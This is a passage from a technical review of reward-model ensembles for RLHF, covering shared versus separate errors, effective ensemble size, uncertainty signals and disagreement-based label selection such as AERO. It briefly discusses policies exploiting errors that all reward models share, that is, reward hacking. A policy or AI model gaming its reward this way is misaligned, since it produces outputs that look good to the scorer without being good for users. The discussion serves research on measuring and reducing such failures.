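The two columns differ by 0.18 in every row. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum for the error of the individual models, but it sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the error of their average. If three models all give a score of 0.5, their disagreement is 0, but the true quality could still be 0.9.

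### Shared errors and separate errors

Afrin and Shihab analyse how the error of the average and the disagreement vary over many responses. They split each model's calibrated score into three parts:

$$r_j(x,a) = q(x,a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,a)$$

The model's offset $b_j$ is the same for every response to the prompt. The error $e_j$ varies between responses and averages zero over the policy's responses. Suppose every model has the same offset, every error has variance $s^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$. A positive $\rho$ means that the models tend to err in the same direction on the same responses.

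The variance of the summed errors consists of $J$ variances of $s^2$, plus a covariance for each of the $J(J-1)$ ordered pairs of models, which averages $\rho s^2$. Dividing the sum by $J$ gives the mean error $\bar e$ and divides the variance by $J^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J s^2 + J(J-1)\rho s^2}{J^2} = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

The expected disagreement follows from the first equation. On average its left side is $s^2$ and the squared error of the mean is $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$, which leaves

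$$\mathbb{E}[D] = s^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = s^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

For four models with $s^2 = 1$, the formulas give:

| Average correlation of errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

As the correlation between the models' errors rises from 0 to 0.6, disagreement falls by more than half, while the error variance of their mean reward almost triples. A developer who chose the ensemble with less disagreement would therefore get the one with the less accurate mean.

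Such correlations can arise when each model's error is the sum of a shared error $c$ and a separate error $u_j$. Averaging $J$ models divides the variance of the separate errors by $J$ but doesn't change the shared error. If each model's error has variance 1 and the correlation is 0.6, the shared error has variance 0.6 and each separate error has variance 0.4. Averaging four models reduces the 0.4 to 0.1, so the averaged error has variance 0.70. Disagreement depends only on the separate errors, which averaging already reduces.

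The table compares whole ensembles, but sample selection also requires contested rollouts to have larger errors than other rollouts scored by the same ensemble, which is not guaranteed. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variances and correlations on every rollout, then $\bar e$ and $D$ are statistically independent, and the mean reward is as accurate on contested rollouts as on others.

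Disagreement can only locate errors in the mean if some rollouts are harder to score than others. If the models' separate errors have variance 0.2 on easy rollouts and 2 on hard ones, the expected disagreement among four models is 0.15 and 1.5 respectively. The estimate for any single rollout is still rough, because with normal errors the standard deviation of $D$ is about 82% of its expected value. Disagreement is more informative when the policy trains on one model's score instead of the average, because $D$ is part of the individual models' squared error.

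Shared errors matter more when a system searches for high-scoring responses. Afrin and Shihab consider a generator that samples $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. The winner's error tends to be positive, because positive errors raise scores. For normally distributed errors, they prove that the winning score overstates quality by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\ln K}$ on average, apart from the constant offset. With 32 responses and four models, the bound is $1.3s$ if the errors are uncorrelated and $2.2s$ if their correlation is 0.6. The proof does not cover a policy that shifts during training towards responses on which the models' calibration fails.

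### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the ensemble's scores can detect a shared error without further assumptions. Their argument takes four steps:

1. Choose any function $h(x,a)$ that averages zero over the policy's responses to a prompt. It could be positive for long responses and negative for short ones.
2. Imagine a second world in which the true quality is $q + h$ instead of $q$, and every model's error is $e_j - h$ instead of $e_j$.
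3. Add up the parts of a score in the second world: $(q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = q + b_j + e_j$. Every model gives every response exactly the same score in both worlds.
4. Any statistic of the scores, including variance, rank correlation and vote entropy, therefore has the same value in both worlds. The error of the ensemble mean does not, since it changes from $\bar e$ to $\bar e - h$.

Suppose every model scores a long answer 0.8 and a short one 0.4. The long answer may really be better by 0.4. Or both answers may deserve 0.6, with every model adding 0.2 for length and deducting 0.2 for brevity. The short answer could even be the better one. Disagreement is zero in all three cases because the models give the same scores. A larger ensemble does not help, because an error shared by every model produces no disagreement, however many models there are.

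Assumptions about the form of the errors can narrow the possibilities. CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues (2026), treats the scores as a mixture of hidden quality and shared confounding factors, and can recover the quality without correct labels if that assumption holds. Without such assumptions, finding the errors requires a measure of quality that does not come from the ensemble's scores, such as a known answer to a maths problem, a set of tests for a program, or a careful human label. Subtracting this measure from each model's score reveals its error, including any part that all the models share.

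A noisy anchor creates the opposite problem by making the models appear to share an error. If the anchor is 0.3 too high on some response, every model appears to be 0.3 too low. The noise adds its full variance to the apparent variance of $\bar e$ and leaves disagreement unchanged. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance was 0.625, but an anchor with noise variance 1 produced an estimate of 1.626.

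Two anchors can remove this distortion. The method measures the ensemble's error against each anchor separately and takes the covariance of the two results. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors, the noise averages out. With two such anchors, the simulation gave 0.623 at the same noise level.

Anchors with independent errors are hard to find for the open-ended tasks that need reward models most. Afrin and Shihab compared two possible anchors, a reward model built on Llama and one built on Mistral. The two models' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the estimated quality lost by picking the response the ensemble scored highest was 4.0 using one anchor and 7.3 using the other.

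A formal guarantee also requires a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of GSM8K answers to try to certify an upper limit on the ensemble's error variance. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the median estimate was 0.017, so the certificate was valid but useless. They calculate that a useful one would need roughly 100,000 pairs.

### How many independent models is an ensemble worth?

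The effective size of an ensemble is the number of models with uncorrelated errors whose average would be equally accurate:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Four models with uncorrelated errors have an effective size of 4. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$, the effective size drops to 1.43, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise it above $1/\rho$, or 1.67.

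Afrin and Shihab measured the effective size of a group of four real reward models: two DeBERTa models of different sizes, a model built on Gemma 2B, and a model built on Mistral 7B. The effective size was 1.56 on answers written by SmolLM2, a very small language model, and 1.49 on answers by a small Qwen model. Those values imply average correlations of about 0.52 and 0.56, so even an unlimited number of models this correlated would be worth less than two independent ones. Pairs of DeBERTa models had effective sizes between 1.09 and 1.16.

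These values depend on the anchor, a learned reward model based on Llama. Independent noise in the anchor would look like error shared by the ensemble's members and make the effective size seem too small. If the anchor shares mistakes with the ensemble, subtracting its score hides them, and the effective size seems too large. The measurement cannot separate the two effects.

The four-model ensemble still did better than a single DeBERTa model when each picked the best of 32 answers. The ensemble's score for its chosen answer overstated quality by 33% less on SmolLM2's answers and 46% less on Qwen's. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one shrank much less, by 10% and 16% respectively. Each ensemble size was tested with only a few combinations of models, so some of the gain may come from which models were added rather than how many.

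Larger models from different developers also have correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to the verdicts of nine frontier judges from seven model families. Afrin and Shihab report that the nine judges amounted to only about two independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. An average correlation does not show how often all the judges fail together, as Chen (2026) proved for models whose answers are either right or wrong.

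Eisenstein and colleagues had found in 2023 that ensembles held up better during optimisation when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in the seed used for reward training. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members rewarded some of the same flaws. Those members shared an architecture and training data, so Kohli's result extends the concern to judges with fewer obvious reasons to make the same mistakes.

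### Does a better way of combining scores help?

If disagreement among reward models marked rewards that were too high, a rule that lowered the scores of responses they disagreed on should select better responses. Afrin and Shihab tested such a rule alongside five others. SmolLM2 generated 32 answers to each GSM8K problem, and five reward models scored them. Afrin and Shihab used the known solutions to determine which answers were correct. They set each rule's parameters on one set of problems and tested the rules on 120 others.

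| Rule for choosing an answer | Problems on which it picked a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Highest score from the best single model | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Highest mean score | 12 |
| Highest minimum score | 13 |
| Highest mean score after a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Highest weighted mean, with weights that minimise error variance | 13 |

The penalty, which subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{D}$ from the mean, solved one more problem than the mean alone. None of the rules differs reliably from the mean. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the 120 problems, but even the most successful rules picked a wrong answer for 31 of those 44.

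Using more models had a clearer effect than changing the rule. The full ensemble picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, averaged over every possible combination of the five models (95% confidence interval: 0.3 to 5.8 points). It also reduced the overstatement in the winning score.

The test could have missed a modest benefit. SmolLM2 solves only about 3% of these problems, so correct answers were scarce. Each problem changes a rule's result by 0.8 percentage points. Three of the five reward models are DeBERTa models. Choosing among 32 answers applies far less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning does.

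### Does the spread in scores predict errors?

Disagreement could still be linked to error in practice, despite the proof about shared errors. On difficult responses, the models may make larger errors of their own and also larger shared errors. Rewards would then be less reliable, on average, for responses the models disagree about. Experiments can test this, although many measure the spread of a single model's scores instead of disagreement among several models.

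Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, test both kinds of signal. Their method, UARM, trains one reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating a response will receive. It uses the median as the reward and an interval around the median as the measure of uncertainty, adjusting the interval on held-out data to contain about 90% of actual ratings. They compare UARM with a deep ensemble, which measures uncertainty by the spread across several separately trained models. All the methods start from the same pretrained reward model.

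The test keeps the half of the examples where a method is least uncertain and measures how well its rewards predict the ratings on that half. The baseline is an ordinary reward model on a random half. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the model explains, with the mean squared error in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, random half | Ensemble, least uncertain half | UARM, least uncertain half |
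|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 (0.611) | 0.395 (0.433) | 0.543 (0.387) |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 (1.481) | 0.632 (0.473) | 0.794 (0.383) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 (0.173) | 0.881 (0.110) | 0.985 (0.013) |

Agreement is a weaker sign of accuracy than the ensemble's error on UltraFeedback suggests. That error is 68% lower than the baseline's, mostly because ratings vary less in the half the ensemble was sure about, which makes them easier to predict. The figures imply a variance of about 1.3 in that half and 3.4 in the random half. $R^2$ accounts for this difference, and by that measure the unexplained share of the variation is only 16% lower on UltraFeedback (0.368 rather than 0.437) and 6% lower on HelpSteer.

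Even those modest gains may overstate the value of disagreement, because an ensemble's average can be more accurate than a single model on any set of examples. A fairer baseline would be a random half scored by the same ensemble. UARM does better than the ensemble on all three datasets, so disagreement among models was not the best available sign of error. Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments use fixed datasets and do not train a policy.

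The comparison in *RewardUQ* covers two kinds of ensemble: 20 small scoring networks on one frozen language model, and eight sets of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model's layers. It also covers two ways to get a spread from a single model. One switches off random parts of the network on each pass, and the other computes how uncertain the weights of the final layer are. Each method produces an interval around every reward, and a comparison counts as confident if the intervals of its two responses do not overlap. Useful uncertainty makes a model confident when it is right and unconfident when it is wrong. The ranking score rewards this:

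$$RS = \frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}$$

Here $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of confident predictions of each kind. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and is confident on 40 of those and on 6 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is $40/84 - 6/36 = 0.31$. If it were confident on 10 of the wrong ones, its confidence would be unrelated to correctness, yet the score would still be 0.20, because the score also rises with accuracy. A positive score therefore doesn't prove that the intervals are informative.

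On RewardBench, the single-model method based on the final layer's weights scored highest in most settings, but it scored lower than the 20 scoring networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The size of the base model, and whether it had already been trained as a reward model, mattered more than the choice of method. Larger base models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

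Both ensembles in *RewardUQ* use one base model, so their members can easily share errors. Gleave and Irving (2022) had the same problem with ensembles of language reward models. According to Afrin and Shihab, they found that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error, partly because the members came from one pretrained model, and that using uncertainty to choose new samples to label did no better than choosing at random.

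### Does the spread in scores predict disagreement among people?

A signal can also be useful for finding responses that people disagree about, although this is a different goal from finding wrong rewards. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of one reward model's scores to find such responses. It rewrites a response several times while preserving its style, scores each version, and takes the standard deviation of the scores. It then compares this with the spread of ratings that several people gave the original response.

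The two spreads had a Spearman correlation of 0.65. This fell to 0.41 after adjusting for the response's length and average reward, so part of the relation came from those simpler features. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, 64 were also among the 100 with the largest spread in the model's scores, compared with 20 expected by chance. Zou and colleagues use the spread to decide which responses people should check, not as a calibrated estimate of how much people disagree.

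DARC uses the spread when it chooses an answer. One version finds the candidates whose risk-adjusted score is close to the best and returns the one with the smallest spread. Compared with choosing the highest average reward, this raised human ratings by 0.13 points on the fifth of prompts with the least human disagreement and by 1.04 points on the fifth with the most. Avoiding contested responses can therefore help when a system has good alternatives. But the contested responses did not necessarily have the wrong rewards, since some people may have liked them.

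Zou and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the same three reward models selected the answers and judged the results. DARC's choice beat the standard choice on 296 of 500 prompts and lost on 36. An error that all three models shared would have counted as an improvement, so this experiment does not show that the chosen answers were better.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model. The model generates a reward by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, as image generators do with pictures, so repeated runs give different rewards for the same response. Thirty-two runs are used to estimate the range of judgments people might make. The model is meant to represent cases where some people rate a response highly and others rate it poorly, which a single average would not show.

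The test data were responses from HelpSteer2 that several people had rated from 0 to 4. The model's rewards formed separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The trend is real but weak as a test for individual responses. About 43% of all the responses had ratings at least two points apart, compared with only about 53% of those with separate reward clusters and about 35% of those without.

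Wang and colleagues use the same model to test more directly whether spread predicts mistakes. For each pair of responses, they count how often one response's sampled rewards exceed the other's, and treat a nearly even split as uncertain. They then discard the most uncertain 30% of decisions.

| Task | Accuracy on all decisions | Accuracy on the 70% kept | Implied accuracy on the 30% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
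| Helpfulness comparisons | 80.8% | 88.1% | 64% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 74.0% | 78.5% | 63% |
| Choosing a correct maths answer | 50.8% | 57.0% | 36% |
| Choosing a correct program | 69.4% | 70.4% | 67% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. Uncertain decisions were less accurate in every row, but the model was still right on most of the discarded comparisons. For programs, uncertainty barely distinguished correct decisions from incorrect ones. A developer who excluded uncertain samples would therefore throw away many correct rewards along with the wrong ones.

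Part of the effect may have little to do with spread. When two responses have nearly the same average reward, their sampled rewards overlap even if each has a small spread, and any reward model is more often wrong on close decisions. Another experiment in the paper isolates the spread better by subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's average reward before ranking. This improved accuracy by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points, a small gain like the one from the disagreement penalty on GSM8K.

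Reinforcement learning would be a harder test than any of these. A policy in training moves towards responses that the reward models score highly, including those that the models all overrate and so disagree about very little. Errors that the models don't share also grow, as the falling correlations in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments suggest. The share of the total error that disagreement can detect therefore depends on which kind grows faster. Measuring that requires correct labels for the policy's own responses at several points in training.

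## Should contested samples be sent for new labels?

New labels should help most when the disagreement between reward models comes from gaps in what they have learned. Researchers in active learning, the study of how to choose training examples, have used disagreement for decades to decide what a person should label. Results with language models conflict. A 2022 experiment found no benefit over choosing at random, while the 2026 method AERO matched or outperformed competing methods with far fewer labels.

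### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, start from the version space, the set of all models that fit every label so far. Each new label removes the models that predicted the opposite answer. If a fraction $v$ of the version space predicts one answer, the expected information from the label, in bits, is

$$I = -v\log_2 v - (1-v)\log_2(1-v)$$

A binary label provides the most information, 1 bit, when the version space (the set of models consistent with the existing labels) splits evenly on the example. A split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47 bits, and a unanimous prediction gives none. The version space is usually too complicated to measure, so Seung and colleagues draw a committee of models from it at random and request a label for an example that divides the committee in half.

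A guessing game illustrates the benefit of choosing queries carefully. A hidden number lies between 0 and 1, and each query tests whether it is above or below a chosen point. A random query often falls outside the interval where the number could still be, so the answer is already known. Ten random queries shrink that interval to an average length of 1/6, while ten queries that each halve it shrink it to 1/1,024.

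For the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, they calculated that error eventually falls exponentially with the number of committee queries, but much more slowly with random examples. Early in training, however, a committee of two did little better than random choice. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, proved that error falls exponentially whenever a two-member committee's queries keep yielding at least some fixed amount of information.

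The 1992 analysis assumes that labels are never wrong and that at least one model in the class fits every label. Neither assumption holds for human preferences. If a labeller errs a quarter of the time, a label on an evenly split example yields 0.19 bits, less than half of what an error-free label yields on the 90–10 example. Disagreement is therefore a poor way to choose samples if the contested comparisons are also the hardest for people to judge.

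### Early tests on reward models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used disagreement to choose samples for labeling in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, and three reward models learned to predict their choices. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and requested labels for those on which the three predictions varied most.

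Gleave and Irving later counted that selecting samples by the variance among reward models beat random selection on about three quarters of the tasks in tests with labels computed from each task's true reward. Christiano and colleagues call this method a "crude approximation" and report that it made performance worse on some tasks. They would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of the information, because variance measures uncertainty about a query's answer, and that answer may make no difference to what the policy should do.

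The timing of labels also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the reward models learned only part of the task. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. *LEMUR* (2026) finds that selection mattered similarly little in simulated control tasks. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed worked modestly better than random choice, but the length of behaviour each comparison covered mattered more.

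Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested disagreement using human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They built every reward model from a copy of one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. They gave each copy a new random final layer and its own version of the data, which left out about half of the comparisons and counted the rest twice. They then retrained all the layers of each copy.

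At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for one of them, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried three ways of choosing: the comparison with the least confident prediction, the one containing the summary that a randomly drawn ensemble member scored highest, and the one with the highest variance across members. Over five random seeds, none produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

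In a second experiment, Gleave and Irving tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one model on the full dataset, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could measure each ensemble's error exactly. The Spearman correlation between variance and error was about 0.25 with three members and reached a maximum of 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error.

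"Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models" suggests that the members of its ensemble were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Staying close to that model lets a reward model learn from few labels, but it also keeps the members alike. The paper did not test this explanation with an ensemble built from several pretrained models. It also notes that the comparisons in the dataset may have been about equally informative, and that newly written summaries might have given the algorithm better pairs to choose from.

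The experiment also left little room for a gain from choosing 4,096 labels well. Even when trained on the full set of about 93,000 comparisons, a reward model of this size agreed with 61.8% of the human labels, only 11.8 percentage points more than guessing would.

### How AERO divides the labelling

Later work moved from fixed datasets to responses the policy generates during training. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reported that a reward model with uncertainty estimates could reach high performance with far fewer queries, although it left the language model unchanged. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) added continuous policy training in a method called SEA. AERO builds on SEA and also uses disagreement to decide which prompts need an oracle label.

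Each round of AERO has six steps:

1. The policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. Twenty small reward models score the responses, and AERO computes the vote entropy of their top choices for every prompt.
3. A threshold divides the batch into contested and uncontested prompts.
4. For each contested prompt, AERO takes the favourite response of one randomly chosen reward model and pairs it with the response against which its margin varies most across the ensemble. The oracle labels this pair.
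5. For each uncontested prompt, AERO takes the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident and uses that prediction as the label.
6. The policy trains on all the labelled pairs with DPO, while the ensemble trains only on the oracle's labels.

The last step keeps the ensemble from training on its own predicted labels. Otherwise each wrong label would reinforce the error that produced it, and the reward models could become more confident without any new information. AERO sends every prompt to the oracle for the first eight rounds, because the reward models start from random weights and their disagreement means little until they have trained on some labels.

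The threshold comes from Otsu's method, a 1979 technique for separating the dark and light parts of an image. It tries every way of cutting the sorted vote entropies into a low group and a high group, and picks the cut that maximises

$$w_0\,w_1\,(u_0-u_1)^2$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the fractions of prompts in the two groups and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their mean entropies. Suppose six prompts have entropies of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Cutting after the third gives $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.033-0.8)^2 = 0.147$. The next best cut, after the fourth, gives 0.117, so the last three prompts go to the oracle.

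The rule is relative to the batch, so if all six entropies were ten times smaller, the same three prompts would still go to the oracle, even though the reward models would agree about nearly everything. In practice, the splits were not extreme. AERO classed between 19% and 66% of prompts as contested across 1,476 batches. In a closer audit of 92 batches, the median vote entropy was 0.41, about what a vote of 17 to 3 produces, and at least a tenth of the prompts typically had unanimous votes.

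AERO drops pairs whose average preference entropy is above 0.6, to remove comparisons with no clear answer while keeping those on which confident models disagree. If ten models give response A a 95% chance of winning and ten give it 5%, the average entropy is 0.20, so the pair stays. If all twenty give it 50%, the average is 0.69, so AERO drops it.

The cut-off does not separate ambiguous comparisons from ones the models have not yet learned to judge, since an untrained model also gives probabilities near 50%. It removed far more comparisons in the rounds just after the start-up period than in later rounds, when it settled at 5 to 10 removals per round. This suggests that many of the early removals were due to lack of training rather than ambiguity.

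### Does AERO save labels?

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with SEA, Online DPO and COPO. Online DPO requests a label for one pair per prompt. COPO, which they adapted to the same setting, encourages the policy to produce unfamiliar responses. They trained all four methods on UltraFeedback prompts. The labels came from a reward model with 8 billion parameters rather than a person, and it always gave the same pair the same label.

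The oracle also compared each policy's responses with those of the initial model to measure progress. On the two smaller policies, AERO had the highest win rate for a given number of labels through most of training. Its lead over SEA was small on Llama and clearer on Qwen.

AlpacaEval 2.0 provides a check that doesn't depend on the oracle. GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with a fixed reference, and the win rate is adjusted for length. The table gives the final win rates, with the number of oracle labels in brackets.

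| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.1% | 10.1% | 29.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.8% (64,000) | 12.9% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| COPO | 11.1% (64,000) | 12.5% (64,000) | 38.9% (38,400) |
| SEA | 11.5% (45,300) | 14.2% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 11.7% (27,300) | 15.3% (31,500) | 44.4% (18,300) |

On the two Llama models, AERO matched SEA with 33% to 40% fewer labels, and on Qwen it did better than SEA with 30% fewer. The results for the 8B model come from a single seed. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an outside judge, the 8B model trained with AERO scored 17.2% after a correction for style, compared with 17.7% for online DPO and 17.0% for the initial model. These differences are within the margin of error.

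AERO trains the policy on labels from its ensemble as well as from the oracle, so using fewer oracle labels does not by itself show that disagreement is a good way to choose prompts. The most informative control sends a random 46% of prompts to the oracle, AERO's average share, and keeps everything else the same. Over three seeds on the 1B Llama model, AERO had a higher mean win rate than this control at every number of labels, and a larger area under the curve in all three paired runs. Choosing prompts by disagreement therefore helped, though three pairs of runs give only a rough idea of how much.

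Other parts of the method mattered less. Removing the entropy cut-off lowered the win rate slightly in the second half of training. For labels made without the oracle, using one random reward model's preference instead of the ensemble's average also did somewhat worse. Sending more prompts to the oracle whenever the ensemble had no confident pair raised the total to about 38,000 labels without improving the result.

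Otsu's method turned out to request more labels than necessary. When Singhal and colleagues instead sent a fixed share of prompts to the oracle, always those with the highest vote entropy, the final win rates against the initial 1B Llama model barely depended on the share:

| Share of prompts sent to the oracle | Oracle labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
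| About 46%, set by Otsu's method | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6% |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

Each fixed share was run with only one seed, and Singhal and colleagues attribute the differences to chance. Almost four times as many labels brought no clear benefit, so a developer could probably label far fewer prompts than AERO does. The result also makes the 46% control less decisive, because if most of the labels at that level add little, choosing them well cannot add much. A random control at 15% would test the value of disagreement where labels are scarce, but the paper does not include one.

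Reward models can agree on a wrong label. AERO picked the ensemble's most confident pair on its least contested prompts, but when the oracle checked 6,381 of the pairs the ensemble had labelled, it agreed with only 76.4% of the labels. The rest were wrong by the oracle's standard. These errors go into the policy's training, and a rule that requests labels only where reward models disagree will miss them. Sending some randomly chosen uncontested prompts to the oracle would at least show how common they are.

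AERO requested fewer labels but used more computation. Over three seeds on the 1B Llama model, it generated 3.84 million responses and used about 160 GPU-hours, while online DPO generated 384,000 and used about 67. SEA needed about 170 GPU-hours because it generates as many responses as AERO and uses the same kind of ensemble. Compared with online DPO, AERO used 93 more GPU-hours and requested 110,200 fewer labels, or about three GPU-seconds per label saved. People would have needed about 9,200 hours to supply those labels at five minutes per comparison, the time Gleave and Irving assume.

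### Allowing for false labels

Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting, a method for learning robot rewards, also requests labels where reward models disagree, but it is designed to tolerate wrong answers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, maintain 16 reward models that fit the labels so far, much like the committee of 1992. For a pair of robot movements, they count the models that prefer the first, $n^+$, and the second, $n^-$, and compute

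$$\mathrm{DIS} = \frac{4\,n^+ n^-}{M^2}$$

where $M$ is the number of models. The score is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. The method rejects any pair with a score of 0.75 or less. A split of 12 to 4 scores exactly 0.75, so at least 5 of the 16 models must dissent before a person sees the pair.

This is a fixed standard, unlike AERO's threshold. When the models agree about most movements, the method keeps generating new ones until it has ten contested pairs. The score depends only on which movement each model prefers, not on how large the margin is. In the earlier example with three reward models, the pairs A–B and B–C would both score 0.89 because each splits the models two to one, although the variance of the margin is seven times larger for A–B.

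Xie and colleagues tolerate some false labels by judging each reward model on a whole batch of labels. They choose a tolerance, such as 20%, so with ten labels per batch, a model survives if it agrees with at least eight. If a single contradicting label removed a model, one false label would eliminate the correct reward for good. They prove that the correct reward always survives if no batch contains more false labels than the tolerance allows. A higher tolerance probably requires more labels, because each batch then rules out fewer models.

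In tests on simulated robots, the method's score on a walking task fell from 459 with no false labels to 417 with 30% of the labels flipped at random. The score of a standard method, which trains three reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, fell from 444 to 277. Both methods chose pairs by disagreement, so the difference comes from how they learn from labels, not from which labels they request.

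Xie and colleagues varied the disagreement threshold in only one experiment. Higher thresholds made learning faster, but the experiment used no false labels, so it did not test whether seeking disagreement still helps when some labels are wrong. Their simulated errors were equally likely on every pair, whereas people probably make more mistakes on close comparisons, which disagreement tends to select. In the main experiments, they also set the tolerance to the true error rate, which a developer would not know. On the walking task, however, a tolerance of 30% worked about as well when the true rate was 20%.

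### Why did AERO gain where Gleave and Irving did not?

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Gleave and Irving | Singhal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | People | A reward model with consistent answers |
| Ensemble | Retrained copies of one language model | Small networks on one shared encoder |
| Material to choose from | Existing pairs of summaries | New responses from the current policy |
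| Number of labels | 4,096 | About 27,300 for the 1B Llama model |
| Samples the oracle did not label | Unused | Used, with the ensemble's labels |
| Measure of success | Accuracy of the reward model | Quality of the policy's responses |

Gleave and Irving's explanation, that reward models from one pretrained model are too similar, cannot fully explain the difference. AERO's reward models have even more in common, because they are small networks that all take the same encoding of each response as input. AERO penalises each network for moving away from its own random starting weights, which preserves differences where the labels do not determine the networks' predictions. The average vote entropy showed no lasting decline during training. The penalty may produce more useful disagreement than Gleave and Irving's method of varying the data, but neither paper tests this.

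Label noise is a more plausible reason. AERO's oracle gives a definite answer to every comparison, however close, so its labels are nearly as free of error as query by committee assumes. Gleave and Irving's labels came from people, whose choices are much less predictable. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested AERO with noisy or human labels. Their entropy cut-off has not been properly tested either, because a consistent oracle never produces the random disagreement that the cut-off is meant to avoid.

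Some evidence suggests that selecting samples by disagreement can still help when labels are noisy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on simulated human choices, drawn at random from a larger model's preference probabilities. Their method uses an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which two responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched conventional training on 200,000. The tenfold gain does not isolate the effect of using uncertainty, because the method also updates the policy continuously and adds a small positive term to each training signal to prevent a collapse in performance. They also used the same simulator to supply the labels and evaluate the results.

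How fresh the responses are may also matter. AERO requests labels for the current policy's responses, as Christiano and colleagues did in their more successful runs, while Gleave and Irving's algorithm had to choose from a fixed collection. But fresh responses also make random selection stronger. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that its selection rule had no consistent advantage over random pairs in online DPO, even though the rule made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long.

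That result is weaker evidence against AERO than it may seem, because the rule Oh and colleagues tested does not use an ensemble. It favours prompts on which the policy's output is most uncertain, and then pairs with the largest gap in the reward that DPO implies, so it selects comparisons with a clear predicted winner. The rule did help in one unstable setting, training the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless. With random pairs, some runs collapsed and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points, but accuracy stayed level with selected pairs.

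Selecting samples by disagreement did not improve Gleave and Irving's reward models at their size and budget, but it did help AERO make better use of labels from a consistent oracle on one small policy. The reasons for the difference remain conjecture. A direct test would repeat AERO and its random control, first sampling the oracle's answers from its preference probabilities and then using labels from people. If AERO's advantage shrank as the labels became noisier, label noise would probably explain the difference. If it did not, the next things to vary would be the ensemble's design and the use of fresh responses.

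## How does an uncertainty mask change the training update?

AERO settles disagreements by requesting labels from an oracle. Many training runs have no oracle, so the policy has to learn from the ensemble's scores. A developer can still control the influence of contested rollouts with an uncertainty mask, a 0 or 1 for each sample that switches part of the training update off or on. The effect depends on where in the update the mask acts, which can change what the policy learns about the other rollouts in the flagged rollout's group.

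### Which samples to keep

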